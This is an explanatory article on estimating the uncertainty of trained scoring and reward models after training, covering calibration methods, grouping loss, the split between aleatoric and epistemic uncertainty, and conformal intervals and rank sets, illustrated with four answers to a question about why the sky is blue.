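# Estimating the uncertainty of a trained scoring model after the fact, and using the entropy of its rankings to decide what to examine

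## Scoring models, ranked lists and kinds of uncertainty

A scoring model is a trained function that gives each item in a set a number, and sorting the items by that number produces a ranking. Search engines use scoring models to order documents, chemists use them to choose which molecules to make, and online platforms use them to decide which flagged posts a moderator sees first. Most of these models return only the number. Cohen, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Relevance Scores are Equal*, criticized this in document search, where a single fixed score per document does not show where in a long list the scores stop being reliable. Uncertainty estimation tries to measure how wrong a score, or the ranking based on it, is likely to be.

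A reward model is a scoring model for answers written by a language model. Its developers collect comparisons in which a person, or sometimes an automated judge, marked the better of two answers to the same question. They then train the reward model to give the better answer the higher score. Developers use these scores to train language models further or to pick the best of several drafts.

### Four answers and one check

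Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a child why the sky is blue, and the chatbot drafts four answers. Answer A is short and compares light to waves. B is longer and more exact, C rhymes, and D wrongly says that the sky reflects the sea. A reward model scores them 2.0, 1.6, 0.3 and −1.0. A human reviewer has time to check one of the four before the chatbot replies.

The four answers form the candidate set, the items that a model scores and ranks together for one request. A candidate's rank is its position once the scores are sorted, so A has rank 1. The label is what the reviewer records after a check, for instance "correct and suitable for a child". The review budget is the number of checks the reviewer can make, here one per request. With an unlimited budget, the reviewer could label everything and would have little use for an uncertainty estimate.

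*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of nearly the same form. For most of its questions, a reward model scores four answers, only one of them correct, and passes if it scores the correct one highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The best model tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 across six kinds of question. It still had the highest score among reward models that output a plain number in the comparison table of *Skill-RM* (2026). The model ranked the correct answer first on 96.7% of safety questions, but on only 66.3% of questions with an exact formal instruction, such as answering without the letter u. A reviewer who always trusted rank 1 would accept a wrong answer to about a third of the questions of this second kind, and could not tell from the ranks which ones.

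### From scores to probabilities

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility add up to 1:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 1

Raw scores obey no such rule. The developers of one reward model, on the page Hugging Face's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, show its scores for two answers to a question about the output range of a sigmoid node, a unit in a neural network. The wrong answer scored 2.33 and the right one 12.44. Neither number means much alone. The difference between them does, because of the way developers train reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, sets out the standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

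P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the two scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The gap of 0.4 between A and B in the sky example gives a probability of 0.60, and the gap of 10.1 on the Hugging Face page gives 0.99996. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, for example if six people in ten prefer A when the formula gives 0.60.

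The softmax function does the same for a longer list. It raises e to the power of every score and divides each result by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

For the four answers this gives 0.526, 0.352, 0.096 and 0.026. Until somebody has compared these figures with real outcomes, it is safer to treat them as the scores converted into numbers that add up to 1 than to conclude that A has a 53% chance of being the best answer. Developers usually fit a reward model to pairs, and that training never tests a claim about four answers at once.

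Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability. For four equally likely outcomes it is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of four items. The entropy of the sky answers is 1.48 bits. A softmax turns the scores of one candidate set into probabilities, and the entropy of those probabilities is the candidate entropy, a single number for how close together the candidates' scores are.

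### Quality, score and order

Someone who asks how uncertain the model is about answer A may be asking one of three things. The first is how good A is, which the model estimates with its score of 2.0. The second is how certain that score is, meaning how much it would change if the developers trained the model again on a different sample of comparisons. The third is how certain the order is, meaning whether A would still rank above B after that retraining.

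Cohen and colleagues point out that a document can sit near the top of a list while the range of plausible scores for it remains wide. The order of two items can also be uncertain when their scores are fairly certain. Suppose the scores of A and B are each accurate to within 0.3. A's score then lies between 1.7 and 2.3 and B's between 1.3 and 1.9, so the ranges overlap and either item could rank higher. *RewardUQ* counts a comparison as confident only if the ranges do not overlap. It also calculates the largest and smallest plausible gaps between the scores, which are 1.0 and −0.2 for A and B, so the probability that people prefer A lies between 0.45 and 0.73.

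Scores can also vary widely while the ranking stays the same. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the ranking nor any probability in the formulas above. Two separately trained copies of a reward model might therefore score the four answers 2.0, 1.6, 0.3, −1.0 and 7.0, 6.6, 5.3, 4.0. The score of A differs by five points between the copies, but the order is the same. *RewardUQ* adds a term to training that pulls scores towards zero, because otherwise the spread between copies can be large but meaningless. The overlap test can therefore be too pessimistic, because if the errors in two scores tend to rise and fall together, the gap between the scores is steadier than either score.

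Which question matters depends on the decision. A reviewer choosing between A and B needs their order, while one deciding whether A is good enough to show anyone needs a score on a scale that stays consistent from one request to the next. Not every model provides such a scale. Cohere, which sells access to a document-ranking model, tells customers in *Best Practices for using Rerank* that the rank is the most important output and that scores shift with the query.

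### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty also differs by cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity in the task, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

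Answers A and B in the sky example show aleatoric uncertainty. Some parents like a short explanation and others an exact one, and if the people who compare such answers split evenly, more comparisons will only confirm the split. RewardBench 2 includes questions of this sort, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. For these, Malik and colleagues ignore the order of the correct answers and check that every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and that the margin between correct and wrong is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

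Answer C illustrates epistemic uncertainty. If the training comparisons contained hardly any explanations in rhyme, the model extrapolated the score of 0.3 from prose, and the score could be far too high or far too low. Training on a few hundred comparisons of rhymed answers would be enough to estimate it precisely.

Entropy gives the distinction a mathematical form. *RewardUQ* uses a standard decomposition for a collection of plausible models, such as copies trained from different random starting points:

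total entropy = disagreement between the models + average entropy within each model

The disagreement between models is the epistemic part, and the average of the models' own entropies is the aleatoric part. If ten copies of a model all give a preference probability of 0.5 for a pair of answers, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If five copies give 0.9 and five give 0.1, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each copy's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, and the other 0.53 bits are disagreement. A user who sees only the average probability cannot tell the two cases apart.

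The difference matters in practice when the decision can wait or somebody can find out more, as a reviewer with one check can. Using the check to compare A with B adds one more opinion on a matter of taste, whereas using it on C gives some evidence about all future rhymed answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the difference may not matter when somebody has to decide at once, because a 50% chance calls for the same bet whatever the reason for it. Many Bayesian statisticians use this argument to justify working with a single probability throughout.

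The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two groups of data points that overlap, so no model can separate them, but measuring one more feature removes the overlap. Similarly, the split over A and B might disappear if the request stated the child's age. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) concludes more generally that what is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

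Papers on reward models therefore divide the kinds of uncertainty differently. *RewardUQ* assumes that each answer has one true reward and that all the noise is in people's choices. Other reward models treat the reward itself as variable, and the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) interprets their predicted variance as ambiguity in the human data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures this ambiguity more directly, by collecting several human ratings of the same item and calculating how much they vary.

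Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare an estimate with, because it is a property of the learner and its assumptions, not of the data. They add that most methods have settings that directly raise or lower the amount of uncertainty reported. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore has to be judged indirectly, for instance by whether it is high where the model turns out to be wrong.

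### What a user can see of the model

Post hoc methods estimate a trained model's uncertainty without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Examples include fitting a small correction to the scores and training a second, smaller model that takes the scores as input. What these methods can achieve depends on how much of the scoring model people can inspect. A model is a black box if people can query it but cannot read its weights or internal states. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, note that many mainstream language models are available only as black boxes.

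White-box access means the model is fully open, and grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, though authors disagree about where. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to a model's internal activations as grey-box, while *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies access to internal representations as white-box. It is clearer to list what a user can obtain.

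| Access | What the user obtains | Use in the sky example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | One number per candidate | The gap of 0.4 between A and B |
| Repeated queries | Fresh scores for the same or reworded inputs | Seeing whether A stays ahead of B when the question is reworded |
| Logits | Raw class scores before normalisation into probabilities | Seeing how far "good" outweighed "bad" for each answer, if the scorer sorts answers into classes |
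| Internal representations | The numbers the model computes on the way to a score | Measuring how far the rhyme in C lies from familiar answers |
| Weights | Every parameter of the model | Altering a copy slightly and watching the ranking |

Some of these levels provide less additional information than they seem to. Many scoring models return the same score every time for the same input, so a user learns nothing from repeated queries unless they change the input. Logits add nothing for a reward model with a single output, because its score is the logit. They are more useful for services like Cohere's, which maps its scores to the range from 0 to 1 before returning them.

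More access to a model generally allows better estimates of its uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, finds white-box methods more precise and black-box methods easier to use across closed systems. Suppliers have reasons to restrict access. Charnock and colleagues mention, for example, that outsiders can work out a model's size and architecture from the log-probabilities it returns.

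### Why retraining may be out of the question

Developers can build uncertainty estimates into a model from the start, most often by training an ensemble, a set of models whose disagreement serves as the estimate. For someone who already depends on a finished model, the first obstacle is usually the resources this takes. The Skywork reward models that *RewardUQ* used as a starting point had been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, and few of their users could repeat that training. Running an ensemble also takes more computing power. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a search system running m models side by side can rank only 1/m as many documents with the same computing power.

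Customers cannot retrain a closed supplier's model, and the supplier may also change it while they are using it. Pinecone, a company that hosts Cohere's ranking models, deprecated one of them on July 1, 2026. According to the notice on Pinecone's *cohere-rerank-3.5* page, requests for that model would go automatically to its successor from August 1. The successor returns different scores, so Pinecone told customers with fixed score thresholds to tune them again. Any uncertainty estimate fitted to the old scores would also need to be refitted.

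A hospital or bank may have already validated a particular set of weights, perhaps with a regulator's approval. Retraining would produce a different model, and even a small change can reorder candidates that the validation covered, so the tests would have to be repeated. Estimating uncertainty post hoc leaves every score unchanged.

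## What a score alone can and cannot show

The least demanding post hoc methods need only the scores and some labelled examples. They convert each score into a calibrated probability, so that about 160 of 200 answers given a probability of 0.8 should be good.

### Three ways to calibrate scores

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

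A reviewer labels a sample of scored answers good or bad, and a computer finds the values of a and b that make those labels most probable. If a = 1.2 and b = −0.9, the four sky answers, with scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.3 and −1.0, have probabilities of 0.82, 0.73, 0.37 and 0.11. These add up to about 2; they need not add up to 1, because several answers to one question can be good. John Platt published the method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) still cites his work in connection with language models.

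Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher-scoring answer is never less likely to be good. Suppose the reviewer divides the labelled answers into five equal bands, from the lowest scores to the highest, and finds that 20%, 50%, 40%, 70% and 90% of them are good. The second and third bands are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both 45%. It can fit any rising curve, but with few labels it also fits random variation in the sample.

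Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. The user chooses the temperature that gives the highest probability to the answers that reviewers picked as best. A temperature of 2 changes the sky probabilities from 0.53, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.03 to 0.40, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.09. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), people often favour the method for its simplicity, and the temperature is typically above 1, which means the raw probabilities were too extreme. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) still lists temperature scaling and isotonic regression as the post hoc calibration methods.

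Platt scaling preserves the ranking as long as a is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses two items, but it creates ties, as in the merged bands, which the user has to break with the raw scores. Temperature scaling keeps the order within a candidate set, but it can change which of two sets looks more certain. Suppose set A has scores of 1, 0.5, −10 and −10, and set B has scores of 1, −0.7, −0.7 and −0.7. At a temperature of 1, the top answer has a probability of 0.62 in A and 0.65 in B. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44. A reviewer who checks the least certain set first would therefore start with A at a temperature of 1 and with B at a temperature of 2.

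### Grouping loss

The common test of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence of language models, warns that a model can do well on this test by giving every prediction a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy. For the best model on RewardBench 2, a constant confidence of 0.815 would be perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of safety questions (96.7% correct) and questions with an exact formal instruction (66.3% correct), but a reviewer could not use it to decide which answers to check.

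A simpler example gives the size of the error. Suppose a model scores every answer in a large set 0.7, while half of the answers have a true probability of 0.9 of being good and half have 0.5. On average 70% are good, so the scores are calibrated, although 0.7 is the wrong probability for every single answer. Grouping loss is the error left when items with the same score have different true probabilities. Under squared error it is the variance of those probabilities:

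grouping loss = ½(0.9 − 0.7)² + ½(0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, count the error once for "good" and once for "bad", which would make it 0.08. They split a model's expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

For the answers that score 0.7, the total of 0.21 consists of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.04 and an irreducible loss of 0.17. The irreducible loss is aleatoric, and the other two are epistemic. Grouping loss can be a much larger share of the total. In an example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group with two subgroups, one in which every patient has cancer and one in which only 20% do. If the subgroups are equally large, grouping loss accounts for 0.16 of a total of 0.24.

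Recalibrating the score cannot reduce grouping loss, because Platt scaling and isotonic regression give equal scores equal probabilities. Whether this matters depends on the decision. If a platform shows every answer with at least a 30% chance of being good, it correctly shows both the 0.9 and the 0.5 answers. If the threshold is 60%, it wrongly shows the 0.5 answers, which are half of the total. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) works out how much such errors harm decisions in general, and identifies when recalibration removes most of the harm and when grouping loss dominates.

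Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in trained vision and language models, especially on data that differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) examines language models' confidence across groups such as nationalities and argues that calibration methods aimed at average performance miss the differences between groups. But an auditor may not know which groups to compare, so *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) searches the inputs for regions of miscalibration without a predefined list of groups.

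### Estimating grouping loss in a black box

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by dividing answers with similar scores into regions according to their other features. It is only a lower bound because it misses any variation within the regions. If 60% of the answers are good in one region and 80% in another of the same size, the grouping loss is at least 0.01.

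Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, developed estimators that approach the true grouping loss as the data grow. Varoquaux (2025), in *Uncertainty in the LLM era*, outlines the idea. The user calibrates the scores and subtracts the calibrated probability from each label, counting good as 1 and bad as 0. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, then sorts the items into groups with similar remainders. On data that the tree has not seen, the user averages the remainders in each group, which shows by how much the model is over- or underconfident there. A machine-written summary of *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* on the site Paper Notes gives the formula:

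grouping loss ≈ sum over groups of (share of items) × (mean remainder² − variance of remainders / number of items)

The subtraction corrects for chance, which adds about 0.017 to the squared mean in a group of 15 answers with a true probability of 0.5. That is almost half of the 0.04 in the example above. Because the tree groups items by their inputs, it can show differences that the score doesn't show, and the user doesn't need the model's weights.

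Melo and colleagues applied the estimators to language models answering questions with inherent randomness. They found substantial grouping loss, which was lower in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* tested 17 language models on US census data and found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Both findings can hold because overconfidence is mostly calibration loss, which the user can remove with a few hundred labels. An instruction-tuned model may therefore give worse probabilities than a model without that tuning before recalibration, but better ones afterward.

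The same estimates can be used to decide when to call a more expensive model. In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes some questions on to a larger one. Melo and colleagues pass on questions with a high estimated excess decision risk, which is the extra loss from acting on the model's probability instead of the true one. A larger model would not help with a question about which shirt Varoquaux is wearing today, because the answer is uncertain for every model, but it would probably help if the small model were unsure of Einstein's birth date. On a task of predicting income, according to the Paper Notes summary, a cascade of Llama models was 4% more accurate than the largest of them alone, at about 30% of its cost. However, the risk estimate compares the small model with the best possible predictor, so it can be high even when the next model in the cascade would make the same mistakes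 and the extra call would not help.

### One probability and two coins

Melo and colleagues have to use the inputs and labels as well as the score, because one probability cannot reveal epistemic uncertainty. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, illustrate this with coins, and the argument runs as follows:

1. For each coin, a model outputs one number, the probability of heads.
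2. One coin is fair, and the model has learned this. The best output is 0.5.
3. Another coin always lands the same way, but the model has no information about which way. Heads and tails are equally plausible, so the best output is again 0.5.
4. The epistemic uncertainty differs. More tosses of the fair coin would not improve the prediction, while a single toss of the other coin would settle it.
5. A method that receives only the output receives 0.5 in both cases, so it must give both coins the same estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

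Such a method must be wrong about at least one of the coins. This argument applies only to methods that use only the output. A user who can see scratches on the coins, or the internal states of the model, may well be able to tell the cases apart.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives many X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly show such a bone and half clearly do not, and the model cannot tell the two halves apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half of the labels are positive in both situations, so collecting more labels of this kind does not show which situation is the real one.

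Two independent labels per item separate the cases. If somebody tosses each of many fair coins twice, a quarter of the coins land heads both times. If half of the coins always land heads and half always tails, half of them do. The general formula is:

variance of the true probabilities = P(both labels good) − P(good)²

This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coins and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the others. For the answers that score 0.7, the probability that both labels are good is ½(0.81 + 0.25) = 0.53. Subtracting 0.49 leaves 0.04, which equals the grouping loss. A simple count would need about 600 pairs to reliably distinguish 0.04 from zero.

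The labels must be independent. If the second reviewer can see the first one's label, the two will agree too often, and real ambiguity will look like a gap in the model's knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues also concede that some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient's health, occur only once.

### Why training on single labels fails

Bengs and colleagues showed that the losses proposed for training a model to output a range of plausible probabilities do not reward a range that reflects the model's actual uncertainty. A developer might want such a range, wide where data are scarce, to avoid collecting second labels. A common loss of this kind averages the ordinary loss over all the probabilities in the range. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and the model can output either exactly 0.7 or an even mixture of 0.6 and 0.8. If the next toss is heads, the squared loss is 0.09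 for the single value and 0.10 for the mixture. If it is tails, the losses are 0.49 and 0.50. The mixture's loss is higher by its variance, 0.01, in both cases, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty about 0.7, whether the data consist of 10 tosses or 10,000.

Adding a penalty for narrow ranges prevents this collapse, but the width then depends partly on the penalty the developer chose. Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which contain only outcomes. To learn a distribution of probabilities in the usual way, a model would need examples of those probabilities.

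Johnson and colleagues replied by changing the data. They train a model to predict two people's labels for the same item, and let it see the first label before it predicts the second. A model that knows the true probabilities gains nothing from the first label. For the fair coin, the probability of heads stays at 0.5 after one head, and for the coin that always lands the same way it rises to 1. The epistemic variance follows from the size of this change:

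variance = P(heads) × (P(heads after one head) − P(heads))

The experimenters tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by more than 50 people, so they could calculate the true spread of human opinion. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels. The table compares each method's predicted error with its actual error. Both are squared errors, summed over the classes and then averaged.

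| Method | Predicted, original | Actual, original | Predicted, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on pairs (better version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The ensemble predicted the same error on both versions, although its real error almost tripled. Evidential deep learning, one of the methods that Bengs and colleagues criticized, underestimated its error by a factor of eight or more.

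Training on pairs produces a new model, so it does not help someone who has to keep an existing one. For existing models, Johnson and colleagues also offer a correction that needs only a set of items with two labels each. For each item, they subtract the model's probability from each label and multiply the two differences. The noise in the labels cancels on average, leaving the squared error of the probability. The intervals they build from this require no assumptions about the form of the true probabilities, but they are wide. Even with perfect variance estimates, a variance of 0.04 gives a 95% interval of ±0.89, which is useless for a probability. The variance has to fall to 0.0004 for the interval to shrink to ±0.09.

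In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) extend Platt scaling in a similar way. Their method adds a little random noise to a trained model's outputs, then fits one curve to the first label in each pair and another to the product of both labels. It uses the two curves to calculate a corrected probability and a corrected epistemic variance. They prove that the error falls roughly with the square root of the number of labelled pairs, and that no method can do substantially better in this setting.

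These replies do not overturn the negative result, because it concerns models that learn from one label per item. They also measure only how much the true probabilities vary among items that the model treats alike, which is narrower than the model's full epistemic uncertainty. This quantity is an average, so it can show that answers scoring 0.7 are a mixed group but not which of them are weak. It does have a true value, though, which Bengs and colleagues had said epistemic uncertainty lacks. Two of them, Waegeman and Hüllermeier, have since moved towards an external standard of this kind. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) judge an estimate by how well it identifies a model's excess error over the best possible predictor.

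### Reward models have no fixed zero

Calibrating single scores makes sense only if a score of 2.0 means roughly the same thing from one request to the next. Reward models trained on preferences offer no guarantee of this. Adding one constant to all the scores in a candidate set changes no preference, and because the training data compare only answers to the same prompt, the constant can be different for each prompt x:

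new score(x, y) = old score(x, y) + c(x)

Here y is an answer to x. The constant could be +5 for the question about the sky and −3 for a question about tax, and the model would have the same training loss with or without it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that even infinite preference data would not determine which version training produces.

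An error bar on a single score can be mostly an artefact. Suppose three separately trained copies of a reward model score answer A at 2.0, 7.0 and −1.0, and answer B at 1.6, 6.5 and −1.3. The standard deviation of A's score is about 4, which suggests very high uncertainty. But all three copies score A higher than B, by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and the standard deviation of that gap is only 0.1. Xu and colleagues conclude that a wide spread in the copies' scores could mean real uncertainty or just different, equivalent solutions. They instead model the difference between two answers' scores, which the data do determine, and use its uncertainty to choose which comparisons a stronger model should judge.

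Someone who has only single scores can subtract each copy's average score for the candidate set before measuring the spread. This removes the constant, but the centred scores show only how an answer compares with the other candidates. If all four answers are bad, the centred scores and their error bars look the same as if all four were good.

Platt scaling on single scores is also limited because the scores have no fixed zero. Suppose two answers to different prompts both score 2.0, but the score includes an arbitrary constant of +1 for one prompt and −1 for the other. Without the constants, the scores would be 1.0 and 3.0. If the Bradley-Terry curve also described the chance that a reviewer accepts an answer, the true probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.95. Calibration gives both answers about 0.84 if the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The spread of the true probabilities around 0.84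 is grouping loss, caused here by the arbitrary constants. The constants also distort any rule that sends every answer below a fixed score to review.

Ratings of individual answers on a common scale would set the zero point of the model's scores, because the model would have a definite number to predict for each answer. Xu and colleagues note that such high-quality ratings are usually harder to obtain than preferences.

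## Adding error bars from labelled examples

Ratings on a common scale cost more to collect than preferences, but about a hundred are enough to put an error bar around every new score. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to build intervals or sets that contain the truth at a guaranteed average rate. Split conformal prediction is the version for a model that is already trained. It needs only the model's scores and assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors.

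### Split conformal prediction

Suppose reviewers have rated 99 answers from 1 to 5 and a scoring model has predicted each rating. (The user of a reward model would first convert its raw scores into predicted ratings, with a curve fitted to other labelled answers.) To build intervals that miss the true rating at most 10% of the time, the user takes these steps:

1. Calculate the error for each of the 99 answers, which is the absolute difference between the prediction and the rating.
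2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest error, say 0.8.
4. Add it to each new prediction and subtract it. An answer with a predicted rating of 3.6 gets the interval from 2.8 to 4.4.

Fermanian, Humbert and Blanchard (2025), in *Transductive Conformal Inference for Full Ranking*, give the general rule. For n labelled items and an error rate of α, the user takes the k-th smallest error:

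k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

P(true rating lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. The added 1 stands for the new answer. Once somebody rates it, there will be 100 errors, and if the order of the answers carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true rating if the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a 90% chance. A poor model has the same guarantee as a good one, but its errors are larger, so its intervals are wider.

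This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 answers was equally probable in advance. This condition holds if the labelled answers are a random sample from the same stream of requests as the new answer. The user also needs at least 9 labelled answers for a 90% interval and 99 for a 99% interval, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

The coverage of a set of intervals is the share of true ratings that fall inside them. The 90% is the average coverage over the samples of labelled answers that the user might have drawn. The long-run coverage from any one sample varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for samples of 99 answers and about 1 point for samples of 999.

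### Averages, selection and shift

The guarantee also averages over the new answers. Suppose that 80% of the requests are safety questions and 20% ask for an answer in an exact format, and that an interval of ±0.8 contains the true rating for 95% of the first kind and 70% of the second. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets the guarantee, but a user who mostly cares about formats gets intervals that miss the true rating about 30% of the time. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild case of this in models that grade answers to questions about images. Coverage fell to 88.9% for the answers that people had rated lowest, because the models tended to score bad answers too high.

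Intervals of constant width don't show which answer is most doubtful, so they don't help a reviewer who can check only one of the four sky answers. The ±0.8 describes the model's typical error. It is the same for A, B, C and D, although the model was trained on many answers like A and hardly any like C.

Coverage can be much worse for the answers that a ranking puts first, because they are selected for their scores and so are not exchangeable with the labelled answers. Suppose four answers are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve. A 90% interval covers the true quality of a randomly chosen answer 90% of the time. But the answer with the highest score has the largest upward error, so the interval covers its quality only if all four errors stay below the upper limit, which has a probability of 0.95⁴, or 81%. With 20 equally good answers, the probability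 falls to 36%.

The opposite mismatch can occur when a platform has rated only its top-ranked answers. Its intervals then suit those answers but may be far too narrow for the rest. The remedy in both cases is to calibrate on the kind of item the interval is for. For example, a user who needs error bars for the first answer in each list should collect ratings of the first answers from past lists.

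Coverage also fails when the data shift. If the mix of requests in the example above changes to 20% safety questions and 80% formats, the same intervals cover only 75% of the ratings. The user would not notice this without rating some of the new answers.

### Scaling, grouping and reweighting

Scaled errors make the width vary from item to item. The user needs an estimate u of the typical error for each item, for instance from repeated queries or from a second model that predicts errors. The user divides each observed error by its u, takes the 90th smallest ratio q, and builds the interval as follows:

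prediction ± q × u

If q is 1.8, an answer with u = 0.2 gets ±0.36 and one with u = 0.8 gets ±1.44. The coverage guarantee holds for any positive u that the user fixes before looking at the labelled errors, even a random number. Good coverage is therefore no evidence that answers with wider error bars have larger errors. To test that, the user has to compare the widths with the actual errors.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applies scaled errors to the ratings of whole language models. A judge model compares the answers of 116 models, and a statistical fit turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. The method divides each error by its standard error before taking the quantile. With a fit to hard verdicts, the median interval was 580 Elo points wide. A "soft" fit narrowed it to 117 points with similar coverage, at 92%. On the usual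 Elo scale, the stronger side has odds of 28 to 1 of winning when the gap is 580 points, and about 2 to 1 when it is 117.

Another repair is to calculate a separate threshold for each group of items, which guarantees the average coverage within each group. Kumar and colleagues divided 14 visual tasks into easy, medium and hard groups. They rounded the intervals to whole ratings, which raised coverage well above the target in all three groups. With separate thresholds, the average interval width fell from 3.55 to 2.96 for easy tasks, out of a maximum of 4. For hard tasks, it rose from 3.63 to 3.78, and coverage rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. The user must define the groups in advance and label enough items in each. If 100 labelled answers are split equally into ten groups, the threshold for each group is its largest error, so one odd rating can set the width for a tenth of the requests.

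Reweighting deals with a shift in the mix of items. Each labelled item gets a weight equal to the share of that kind of item among the new requests divided by its share among the labelled ones. In the changed-mix example, a safety question has a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and a format question a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The user then takes the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, including the new item's weight in the total. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, so a hundred labelled answers with these weights are about as informative as 31 with equal weights.

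Reweighting requires the user to know or estimate the share of each kind of question, and it can't account for a kind of answer that nobody has labelled. It also assumes that the model's errors on each kind of question are the same as before. If people have started to write trickier format instructions, the old errors will be too small, however they are weighted.

### Sets of plausible ranks

Ranks cause a problem in the first step because an item's rank depends on the other items. Suppose people have ordered three answers, and a model ranks them together with two new answers that nobody has judged. The best of the three could be first, second or third among the five, depending on how good the new answers are. Even though people have labelled this answer, we don't know its true rank, so we can't calculate the error in its predicted rank.

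Because the answers are exchangeable, the three labelled ones are equally likely to occupy any of the ten possible combinations of places among the five. The best labelled answer ranks first overall in six of these combinations, second in three and third in one, so the probabilities of these ranks are 60%, 30% and 10%.

Fermanian and colleagues build their method on this kind of calculation. They simulate many random orders to find a range of possible ranks for each labelled item, making the ranges wide enough that there is a 98% probability that they all contain the true ranks. For each item, they assume the largest error its range allows. They take a slightly higher quantile of these errors than usual, 92% for a target of 90%, to allow for the 2% of cases in which at least one range misses the true rank. This quantile sets the size of the error bar around the model's predicted rank for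 each new item.

One measure of error is the difference between the predicted and true rank, which gives nearly every item a set of ranks of the same width. Another is the difference between the item's score and the score it would have needed for its true rank. This second measure gives wider sets where many scores lie close together, because a small change in score there moves an item past many others.

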